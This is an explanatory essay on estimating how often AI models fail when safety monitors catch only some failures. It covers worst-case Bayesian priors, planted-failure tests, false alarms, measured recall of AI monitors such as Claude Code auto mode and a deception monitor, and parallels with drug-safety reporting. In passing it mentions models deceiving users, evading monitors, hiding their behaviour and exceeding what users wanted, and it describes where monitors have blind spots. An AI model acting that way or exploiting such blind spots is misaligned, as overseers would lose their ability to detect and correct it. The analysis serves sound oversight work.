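In the early 1990s, experts reviewing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, could not agree that its protection software would fail on at most one in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall an informal argument from that time. People were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so they felt safe treating one in 1,000 as the true figure.

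Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. The worst prior puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x on certain failure, so the chance of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. To support a figure of one in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to be useful, but a little evidence greatly improves the result. With 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. It never drops below 0.0005, however long the software runs, because the assessor has expressed no confidence in any lower bound.

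These results assume that the testers recognize every failure. If they recognized one in five, the same 50 demands would lower the worst case only to about 0.00087.

### The two-point calculation

The same approach works for λ. Suppose an assessor reviews a model with a separate safety filter and, after extensive tests of the filter, has confidence φ = 0.9 that λ is at most ε = 1 failure per million conversations. The running prior gives such low rates a probability of only 2%. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that λ is at most B = 10.

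Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove that the worst prior for such a claim puts all its probability on two points. After a period with no detected failures, the two points are easy to find. The probability of silence, e^(−npλ), falls as λ rises. The prior that most weakens the claim therefore puts φ at ε, where silence is least probable among the rates the assessor considers likely. It puts the remaining 1 − φ just above B, where silence is most probable among the rates that would make the claim false. Bayes' rule then gives

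confidence that λ ≤ B = φe^(−npε) / [φe^(−npε) + (1 − φ)e^(−npB)]

After a million conversations with no detected failures, confidence rises from 0.9 to almost 1 if monitoring detects every failure, to 0.98 if it detects each failure with probability p = 0.2, and to 0.93 if p = 0.05. Confidence reaches 0.95 after 83,000 conversations with no detected failures if detection is perfect, and after 1.7 million if p = 0.05.

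Zhao and colleagues applied this calculation to fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and the hypothetical manufacturer aims for a rate a hundred times lower. A classical analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles match human drivers. Under the worst-case method, an assessor needs 69 million miles if they start out 90% confident that the manufacturer has met its goal, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident. The worst-case method requires fewer miles than the classical analysis whenever the initial confidence is above about one half.

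The worst-case method requires far more miles once a failure occurs, because the worst prior changes with the data. To support a rate of 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles after one fatality, the classical method requires 243 million miles, a uniform prior 1.15 billion, and the worst case 3.9 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. After a fatality, the least favourable assumption is that a safe vehicle is almost perfect, since such a vehicle would hardly ever have had the accident. Zhao and colleagues set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ fatalities per mile to allow for hardware faults such as a burst tyre, and the worst prior puts all of φ at that floor.

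The result therefore depends on the lower bound placed on the failure rate, which few people would think to question. In the filter example with p = 0.2, one detected failure in the first million conversations lowers confidence to 0.39 if the assessor can rule out rates below 0.1 per million. If the assessor can rule out only rates below 0.01 per million, confidence drops to 0.06. With no lower bound, it would be zero.

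### When the dangerous case is harder to detect

The analysis so far assumes that monitoring catches the same share of failures whether λ is 1 or 10. Suppose instead that it catches every failure when λ = 1 but only one in twenty when λ = 10. Confidence then falls from 0.9 to 0.85 after a million conversations without a detected failure, and to 0.06 after ten million.

Detecting no failures is evidence against safety here because a safe, closely monitored model would have shown some by now. In ten million conversations, the safe model would produce ten failures on average, all of them detected, so the probability of detecting none is about 1 in 22,000. The dangerous model would produce a hundred failures on average, but monitoring would catch only about five, so the probability of detecting none is about 1 in 150. Detecting no failures is therefore about 150 times more likely with the dangerous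 model than with the safe one.

In general, if p_ε and p_B are the detection probabilities at the two rates, n million conversations without a detected failure multiply the odds in favour of safety by

exp[n(p_B·B − p_ε·ε)]

Silence is evidence of safety only if the dangerous model would have a higher detected rate than the safe one. With perfect detection at λ = 1, this means that monitoring must catch more than 10% of failures at λ = 10:

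| Share of failures caught when λ = 10 | Confidence after 1 million conversations | After 3 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

A high failure rate λ and poor detection can have a common cause. For example, a model that has learned to hide what it is doing may also misbehave more often, and a grader built from the same model as the safety filter may miss the failures that the filter lets through. But detection can also improve as λ rises, if frequent failures prompt complaints and closer checking. Detecting no failures is then stronger evidence of safety than a constant detection probability p would suggest.

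### Doubts about independent tests

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found a similar reversal without varying the detection probability. They let each test's outcome depend on the outcome of the previous test. In the extreme case, every later test repeats the first result. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so a long run of successes would provide no more evidence than a single success.

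Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has a complete prior for the failure probability but gives a 5% chance to positive correlation between successive tests and 5% to negative correlation. As tests accumulate without a failure, worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000 rises at first but eventually falls to zero. They prove that this fall occurs if there is any chance of positive correlation, however small. Doubts about negative correlation make no visible difference. A run of successes could be misleading, for example, because a faulty checking procedure lets failures go undetected.

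The possibility of broken monitoring, raised in the previous section, has a similar effect in the filter example. Suppose p = 0.2 when monitoring works, and the assessor allows a 5% chance of a complete breakdown but does not say whether it is more likely at one failure rate than at the other. The worst prior assigns the whole 5% to the dangerous case. Confidence then rises to 0.93 after one million conversations, but falls to 0.71 after ten million and 0.25 after twenty million.

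### Evidence from an earlier version

A good record for an old version can also be evidence against the new one. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old, instead of using the old version's record as a prior. In one set of examples, the assessor is 95% confident of this and 90% confident that the old version's failure probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to show that the new version's is below 10⁻⁸.

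Worst-case confidence in the new version rises with failure-free runs of the old version until roughly 500 million runs, then falls with every further one. The stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that the new version is worse than the old one, but don't specify how reliable either version is in that case. The worst prior puts that 5% on the case in which the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses its target. The longer the old version runs without failing, the more probable this case becomes.

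### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. The assessor knows the number of failures but may not know their types. The paper does not model missed failures or successes recorded as failures. It mentions wrong labels, uncertain counts and partly observable events only as problems outside its analysis.

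The missing labels make no difference until a failure occurs, but after even one failure they can greatly change how many more correct decisions the assessor needs. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, and the assessor began with 90% confidence that its error probability was at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. An assessor who ignores the type of error needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type and can set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type separately needs about ten trillion. If the assessor can set a floor only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

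Knowing a failure's type makes the worst case worse because it allows a more specific suspicion. A sceptic who knows that the monitor missed a danger can suppose that a good monitor would almost never miss one, even if it sometimes intervened needlessly. An assessor who ignores the type treats either kind of failure as compatible with a good monitor. To stay conservative when the types are not recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and reporting the lowest.

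The same rule would be valid when some failures are missed, provided confidence is calculated for every possible true number of failures. But the lowest confidence is zero unless evidence about detection limits how many failures could have been missed.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the worst case when an assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of several ranges. With a uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46. If the assessor states only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the requirement rises to 46,861. As the assessor divides the scale into finer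 ranges, less of the prior is left unstated and the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

Critics can object that no sensible person would believe what the worst priors imply, such as that a nearly perfect old version makes its successor inadequate. Salako, Strigini and Zhao agree that experience would not usually support this belief and expect readers to reject it, but they give three possible causes of an absurd worst prior. The assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports, or made a mistake in translating the evidence into probabilities. The absurd prior may also be the limit of a series of plausible ones, in which case disliking its conclusion is no reason to exclude it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) add that the worst prior matters even if nobody holds it, because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule it out.

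The first of the three causes explains much of the reversal in the filter example. The worst prior there puts all of the 0.9 at 1 failure per million, because the assessor said nothing about lower rates. Suppose the assessor can also defend a 10% probability that λ is 0.01 or less. Confidence after ten million conversations with no detected failures is then 0.99 instead of 0.06, even if monitoring catches only one failure in twenty in the dangerous case. Since a modest belief about very low rates reverses the conclusion, an assessor should look for such beliefs before accepting the figure of 0.06.

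The reply is weaker against the complaint that worst cases are too pessimistic to guide action. With only the original beliefs, the least favourable prior gives a confidence of 0.06, but the most favourable gives 1, because those beliefs allow a prior that puts all its probability on λ being below 10. A range that wide is a good reason not to claim that the model is safe, but it can't show whether withdrawing the model would do more good than harm. Withdrawal has drawbacks too, especially if users go back to a worse model. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

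The width of the range helps an assessor decide what to investigate next. In this example, more silent conversations would only lower the bottom of the range, while evidence that monitoring still catches at least one failure in five when λ is 10 or more would raise the bottom from 0.06 to above 0.9999.

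## Measuring the detection probability

To show that monitoring still catches at least one failure in five, a developer needs to know of some failures independently of the monitoring. Reviewers can look for these in conversations that the monitor did not flag, choosing either at random or from those it came closest to flagging. The developer can also create failures and insert them into the monitored stream.

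### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged records

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied a class of bugs in AI compilers, which turn a model's operations into instructions for chips. Language models screened 7,509 public records and kept 780, and human reviewers confirmed 264 bugs of this class among them. To find out what the screen had missed, two people independently read a random sample of 600 of the 6,729 rejected records without seeing the models' decisions. They found four bugs that the screen should have kept.

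Scaling up the four misses in 600 records gives 6,729 × 4/600, or about 45 missed bugs. The screen's recall, the share of real bugs it caught, was 264/(264 + 45), or about 85%. The 95% interval for the missed bugs is 14 to 111, which puts recall between 70% and 95%. The 600 records came from three random samples of 200, which had zero, three and one misses. Used separately, the samples give recall estimates of 100%, 72% and 89%.

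This design works when missed failures are fairly common. *TensorBound*'s reviewers found about one missed failure in every 150 rejected records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 cases.

Failures in the running example are far rarer. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, monitoring could still be missing 1,000 failures per million conversations, a hundred times the forecast rate. If monitoring detected three failures in the first million conversations, its recall could be anything from 0.3% to 100%. To lower the bound on missed failures to 10 per million, reviewers would have to read 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

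An estimate of the detection probability also has to weight each reviewed sample by the size of the group it came from. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 248,817 source files for security weaknesses in servers that connect AI models to outside tools. A manual check of 120 unflagged files found two real weaknesses, both of the same class. The scanner's recall for that class was 33 out of 35, or 94%, in the hand-labelled sample. But the sample included 42 flagged findings of that class and only 120 of about 244,000 unflagged files. If those 120 files were typical, the scanner missed weaknesses in about 4,000 files (interval 1,200 to 14,000). It made only 4,719 findings, many of them false alarms. Kraishan gives the miss rate but treats recall in the whole population as unidentifiable.

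### Sampling by monitor score

Many monitors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Missed failures probably cluster just below it, so reviewers can read more conversations there and fewer elsewhere. They then weight each failure they find by the number of conversations in its group divided by the number reviewed. Here is how 3,000 reviews might be divided over a million conversations:

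| Monitor score | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | 95% upper bound on missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Middling | 20,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 40 |
| Low | 979,000 | 500 | 0 | 5,900 |

A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the four failures. If monitoring had detected three others, the developer now knows of at least seven, so monitoring caught at most 43% of all failures. The design can show that detection is poor but not that it is good, because the 979,000 conversations with low scores could contain thousands of failures. A single failure among the 500 reviewed from that group would have added almost 2,000 to the estimated total. To conclude that recall is high, the developer has to assume that failures rarely get low scores, which is false if the monitor has a blind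 spot.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used this design to count police crash reports in Texas that mention a pregnancy. A keyword search found 6,840 candidates among about five million reports. A language model that returns only probabilities confirmed 5,333 of them, then scored 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the keywords had missed. People who could not see the model's answers checked a sample chosen using its probabilities. After reweighting, the model's recall was 99.9%, and the corrected total was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

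That recall measures how well the model finds pregnancies that officers recorded. Birth statistics suggest that officers mention a pregnancy for only about 3% of the pregnant drivers involved in crashes. An AI developer can similarly overestimate p if it uses its grader's recall on stored conversations, because many failures leave no visible sign in the conversation or occur in conversations the grader never checks.

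### Planting known failures

The developer can create failures instead of searching for them. It inserts them unmarked into the monitored stream, counts how many are confirmed as failures, and excludes them from the detected count k. The inserted failures have to go through every detection step, including human confirmation.

Suppose monitoring detects 16 of 20 planted failures. A uniform prior on p then becomes Beta(17, 5), which has a mean of 0.77 and a 90% range from 0.62 to 0.90. If monitoring detects no real failures in the first million conversations, the mean of λ falls from 10 to 2.1 per million, compared with 5.8 under the uniform prior. If it detects three, the mean is 5.2 instead of 8.3. Under the uniform prior, the mean never falls below 5, so the 20 planted failures make possible a lower estimate than any number of conversations without a detected failure could produce alone.

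Planting can also test human monitors. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, a coding agent that asks for permission before it acts. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, a classifier that can approve or block actions for the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. None of their own code was at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users.

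The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Estimates from overlapping detection sources usually assume that misses are independent, which here would have given a total of 978 commands instead of 1,053.

The calculation for the running example assumes that monitoring detects natural failures as readily as planted ones. This is doubtful, because the person who writes a planted failure knows what the monitor checks for and may make the failure too obvious. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of failure and the 95% interval for the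 17% figure is about 9% to 30%. Even the real cases may be too easy to detect, because the set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Planting harmful requests is more likely to overstate the detection probability than planting complete failures. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds that models and monitors both tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Suppose a developer plants 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 80 and answers 20. If the monitor flags all 80 refused requests and eight of the answered ones, it has caught 88% of the requests but only 40% of the failures.

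### Widening the beta distribution

A developer can allow for artificial test cases by giving them less weight. If each planted failure counts as a quarter of a natural one, 16 hits and 4 misses become 4 and 1, and the distribution for p is Beta(5, 2). This is wider than Beta(17, 5), but the mean only falls from 0.77 to 0.71. A developer that suspects planted failures are too easy to detect should also lower the mean.

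The auto mode figures give a rough size for this correction. The odds of detection were about 16.5 to 1 for synthetic cases and 4.9 to 1 for real ones, a ratio of 3.4. In the running example, Beta(17, 5) puts the odds at 17 to 5, and dividing them by 3.4 gives even odds, or p = 0.5. The ratio may differ for another monitor, so suppose the developer treats a factor of two in either direction as one standard deviation on the log-odds scale. Adding the sampling error from only 20 planted failures gives a log-odds standard deviation of about 0.9, the same as that of Beta(3, 3).

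| Knowledge of detection | Distribution of p | Mean of λ after 1 million silent conversations | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| 16 of 20 planted failures, at full weight | Beta(17, 5) | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| The same, at a quarter of the weight | Beta(5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| The same, with natural failures harder to detect | Beta(3, 3) | 3.9 | 1.0 |

After one million conversations, the last row shows only about half of the apparent gain from planting failures, but the estimate still falls as more conversations pass without a detected failure. Planting more failures would remove only the sampling error. As long as the factor of two remains uncertain, the distribution can't become narrower than about Beta(4.6, 4.6). To narrow it further, the developer has to measure how detection differs between planted and natural failures, which requires some natural failures.

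### False alarms

Planted failures cannot reveal how often a monitor flags a conversation in which nothing went wrong. As *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes of its own tests of eight monitors, a set that contains only errors can measure recall but not specificity, the share of error-free cases that a monitor correctly passes. The calculations so far have assumed that every counted failure is real. Without that assumption, the share of conversations that the monitor flags, a, has two parts:

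a = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Here π is the true share of conversations with a failure, Se is the recall (also called sensitivity) and Sp is the specificity. Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

A small error in Sp can change the result substantially. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for deception. It flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in a set of conversations representative of real use. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, its recall was 84%. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, the true rate of deception is 0.021/0.84, or 2.5%. If it flags 1% of honest responses, the true rate is 1.3%, and if it flags 2%, the rate is 0.1%.

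OpenAI also gives the monitor's precision, the share of flags that were correct, as 81%. We can't assume the same precision on real traffic, because precision depends on how common deception is in the test set. If half of that set had been deceptive, a recall of 84% and a precision of 81% would imply false alarms on about 20% of honest conversations. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged far more than 2.1% of responses in real use.

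For rare failures, the Poisson form is more convenient. Detected failures and false alarms are independent Poisson counts, so their sum is a Poisson count too:

flags ~ Poisson(n(λp + f))

where f is the number of false alarms per million conversations. Counts alone now say even less than before. A high flag count no longer proves that the true rate is at least as high, because all the flags might be false alarms.

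Auto mode's false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of conversations would produce 4,000 false alarms per million. With λ = 10 and p = 0.8, it would also produce eight real detections per million. The total number of flags per million would have a standard deviation of about 63 from chance alone, which is too large for the eight real detections to be noticeable. Even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate f exactly, it would need about a billion conversations to estimate the detected rate with a standard error of 2 per million. In practice, it would also have to know f to within about one part in 2,000.

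Checking the flags by hand solves the problem with much less work. Reading 4,008 flagged conversations at five minutes each takes about 330 hours, and the false alarms can then be removed from the count. When Kraishan checked 294 of the security scanner's findings, only 56% were real, from 93% in the most clear-cut class to 17% in the least. Applying each class's precision lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Checking can also show that a failure was defined incorrectly. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate disallowed text, and translating it did not break OpenAI's policies.

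Confirmation lowers recall, though. Auto mode first applies a quick filter that flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A second, more careful stage reviews only what the filter flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A developer that measures p before the confirmation step and counts failures after it will underestimate the failure rate.

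A low flag rate limits the false-alarm rate. In the data of Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4's observed rate of self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000 responses, so the grader's false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. But a false-alarm rate of 2 per 100,000 would account for over half of the observed rate. Because the same grader produced both the observed rate and the forecast, false alarms would add the same amount to each and make the two agree more closely than the true rates do.

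### A judge that caught about one problem in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured the recall of a language model that judged conversations with an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. The judge scored each one for understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and a separate gate decided whether it passed or failed. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls, and their findings served as the ground truth.

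In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found, a recall of 22% (interval 6% to 55%). Recall pooled across batches was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These figures count different things. Recall on ordinary orders may be higher, because the generated conversations contained many of the situations that the judge handled worst.

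The judge had flagged most of the faults that the system missed. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described faults in the order or its confirmation. It filed 113 of those under brand voice because its scoring scheme had no category for them. None triggered a gate failure, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Testing the judge alone would have shown high recall on these faults, even though the whole system's detection probability, p, was close to zero.

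The gate's failure rate of 0% places no upper limit on the true rate. With a = 0, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, whatever the recall. The rule of three can't provide an upper limit either, because it requires a lower limit on recall, and a gate that caught none of 23 known defects may well have a recall of zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can bound the true rate here.

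They calculate that if a gate flags 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, assuming a recall of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, since nobody had measured the specificity.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations and flagged 15 and 9 as defective. They disagreed on eight, seven of them because one annotator had missed a real defect. Recall calculated against human labels is likely to be too high when those labels omit real defects.

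The large AI companies have published higher figures for their own monitors. These include the 84% for the deception monitor and the 83% for auto mode on real cases. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* also reports OpenAI's figure of 84% for the misuse monitor of ChatGPT agent, an assistant that uses tools. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic failures. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic.

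An outside test of auto mode gave a much lower recall. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) used 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The prompts led to 253 actions, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 it should have blocked, or 81%. Another language model labeled the actions, with some human checking. The miss rate was 70% for actions that reached the classifier. Others never reached it, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check. Because the prompts were ambiguous, 81% is a poor guide to everyday use. However, a recall measured on the classifier alone would omit the unchecked edits.

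### Dividing a budget between exposure and validation

Checking everything with a cheap, fallible method and a random part of it with an accurate one is called double sampling. Tenenbein worked out its statistics in 1970. If N records get the cheap check and m of them also get the accurate one, the variance of the estimated failure share is approximately

π(1 − π) × [(1 − K)/m + K/N]

where K is the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. For rare failures without false alarms, K is nearly equal to p. Take λ = 10 per million, p = 0.3, a million monitored conversations and 3,000 accurate reviews. The first term alone gives a standard error of 48 per million and the second only 1.7. The approximation is crude with so few failures, but it leaves no doubt that the money should go to accurate reviews.

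In 1991, Whittemore and Gong extended double sampling to Poisson regression to estimate death rates from cervical cancer when some records give the wrong cause of death. In 2006, Stamey and colleagues developed a Bayesian hierarchical version that estimates Poisson rates and reporting probabilities together.

With planted or otherwise known failures, the trade-off is simpler. If monitoring detects k failures in deployment and c of the known ones, the relative variance of the estimated failure rate, leaving the prior aside, is about

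1/k + (1 − p)/c

With three failures detected in deployment and three of ten known failures caught, the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of 75%. Ten times the exposure lowers it to 52%, ten times as many known failures lowers it to 60%, and doing both lowers it to 24%. Once one source of error is much larger than the other, reducing the smaller one barely helps, so the number of known failures caught should grow along with the number detected in deployment.

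The best number of known failures also depends on cost. If monitoring a million conversations costs A times as much as obtaining one known failure, the best number per million conversations is √(λ(1 − p)A). With λ = 10, p = 0.3 and A = 100, it is 26. The formula assumes that known failures resemble natural ones. If the known failures are planted, doubt about that resemblance leaves some uncertainty in the detection probability that planting more can't reduce. Once only that uncertainty remains, a developer would do better to pay reviewers to look for natural failures near the monitor's threshold.

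### When to measure again

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* concludes that a monitor's value depends on the model it protects and the traffic it checks. A change to the model can therefore lower p even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a model fails 10 times per million conversations. Six failures are obvious, with a 90% chance of detection, and four are subtle, with a 10% chance. The average p is 0.58. An update removes all the obvious failures. The true rate falls to 4 per million, but the detected rate falls from 5.8 to 0.4. A developer that still divides by 0.58 will estimate 0.7 per million, less than a fifth of the true rate. Such updates are likely, because developers mostly fix the failures they detect.

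Changes to the monitor are easier to handle, since the developer can run a stored set of failures through the new version. Even an improved monitor can miss failures it used to catch. On attacks that Apollo Research had kept back, the strengthened auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The developer also has to keep some failures hidden from the engineers, because a stored set loses its value if they tune the monitor on it.

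The detection probability p changes when users move to new languages, longer sessions or different products, or when they become less attentive, as the testers did after 50 requests. After a moderate change, an old measurement still carries some information, so the developer can reduce its weight as with planted failures, for instance by replacing Beta(17, 5) with Beta(5, 2), and then update on new test cases. After a major change, such as a model that hides its reasoning, starting again from the flat prior is safer.

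## How drug-safety surveillance corrects for under-reporting

Drug regulators also have to combine a pre-release estimate with an incomplete count. A clinical trial of a few thousand people is large enough to measure how often a new drug causes common side effects, but not rare ones. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people with no case of a given reaction can't rule out a rate of just under 1 in 1,000. After approval, millions of people may take the drug, and regulators rely largely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected reactions. The detection probability p here is the reporting fraction, the share of reactions that somebody reports.

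### How large the reporting fraction is

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The corresponding reporting fractions are 6%, 18% and 2%, and they turn the same count into very different totals:

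| Reporting fraction | Multiplier | Reactions implied by 12 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 600 |
| 6% | 17 | 200 |
| 18% | 5.6 | 67 |

About half of the estimates lie outside even this range. Averaging the fractions before dividing also understates the mean multiplier. The mean of the three fractions is 8.7%, which gives a multiplier of 11.5, but the mean of the three multipliers is 24. The lowest fraction contributes most of that mean because the multiplier, 1/p, grows quickly as the fraction p approaches zero.

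Suppose the developer in the running example relied on user complaints alone and considered the three fractions equally likely. Three confirmed complaints in the first million conversations would raise its estimate from 10 failures per million to 14.5. This is lower than the 50 obtained by dividing three by the median fraction, because it also takes into account the forecast and the fact that three complaints are more probable at a fraction of 18% than at 2%. If the first million conversations produced no complaints, the estimate would fall only to 8.0, compared with 1.7 if every failure were detected.

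Reporting is usually more complete for vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, estimated its reporting fraction by comparing the rate of reported cases with the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to the electronic health records of several large healthcare organisations. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the fraction ranged from 13% to 76% across seven vaccines. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, it ranged from 12% to 64% across three.

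The 64% figure, for the human papillomavirus vaccine, is very uncertain because the Datalink had only one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome in 2.8 million doses. The 95% interval for that rate allows a reporting fraction anywhere from about 12% to 100%. For some vaccines, the VAERS figures also included reports that nobody had checked against the formal case definition. Any false reports among them would make reporting look more complete than it was.

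### What changes the reporting fraction

Serious reactions are generally more likely to be reported than mild ones, but not reliably so. Miller and colleagues cite a 1995 comparison in which VAERS received reports of 68% of paralytic polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but less than 1% of rashes after the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir could compare, the median reporting fraction was 5% for all reactions and 20% for the more serious ones. In the hospital studies, it was only 5% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* mentions a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Of 674 episodes over six years, doctors and others had reported only 4% to the national programme.

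The records used to measure the reporting fraction can be incomplete too. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, divided British reports of 20 types of reaction by the corresponding hospital admissions. The ratios ranged from 0% to 130%, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%. A ratio above 100% can't be a true reporting fraction, and the most likely explanation is that the hospital records did not identify every drug-induced admission.

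Publicity can raise the reporting fraction within months. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the CDC and state health departments promoted reporting to VAERS. Miller and colleagues estimate that VAERS received reports of 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the pandemic vaccine, compared with 13% to 27% for the other six vaccines. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after the pandemic vaccine, the estimated fraction was 55% among men aged 17 to 44 in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may explain the higher figure, although the two estimates rest on only five and eight reports.

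Doctors are also more alert to problems with a new drug than with a familiar one. The Weber effect, named after a 1984 study of anti-inflammatory drugs, is a rise in reports over a drug's first two years on the market followed by a decline. Later research has not found this pattern for every drug. Where it does occur, a falling count may only mean that doctors have stopped reporting a reaction they now expect. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong relationship between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes, both of which can change even when the drug does not.

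### Comparing reports with reports

Regulators often know neither the exposure n nor the reporting fraction p. Disproportionality methods need neither, because they test whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same test could be applied to a database of 11,000 AI failure reports, 140 of which concern invented tool results. If 1,000 of the reports are about model A, the expected number of those that concern invented tool results is 1,000 × 140/11,000, or 12.7. If the actual number is 40, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 3.1.

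Such ratios are unstable when the expected count is small. A single report where the analyst expected 0.01 gives a ratio of 100. In 1999 William DuMouchel published an empirical Bayes method for the FDA's database that reduces this instability. It treats each observed count as a Poisson variable whose mean is the expected count times an unknown ratio. All the ratios share a common prior, a mixture of two gamma distributions. The analyst estimates that prior from all the drug–reaction pairs in the database, much as the hierarchical model for transport error used data from all failure categories.

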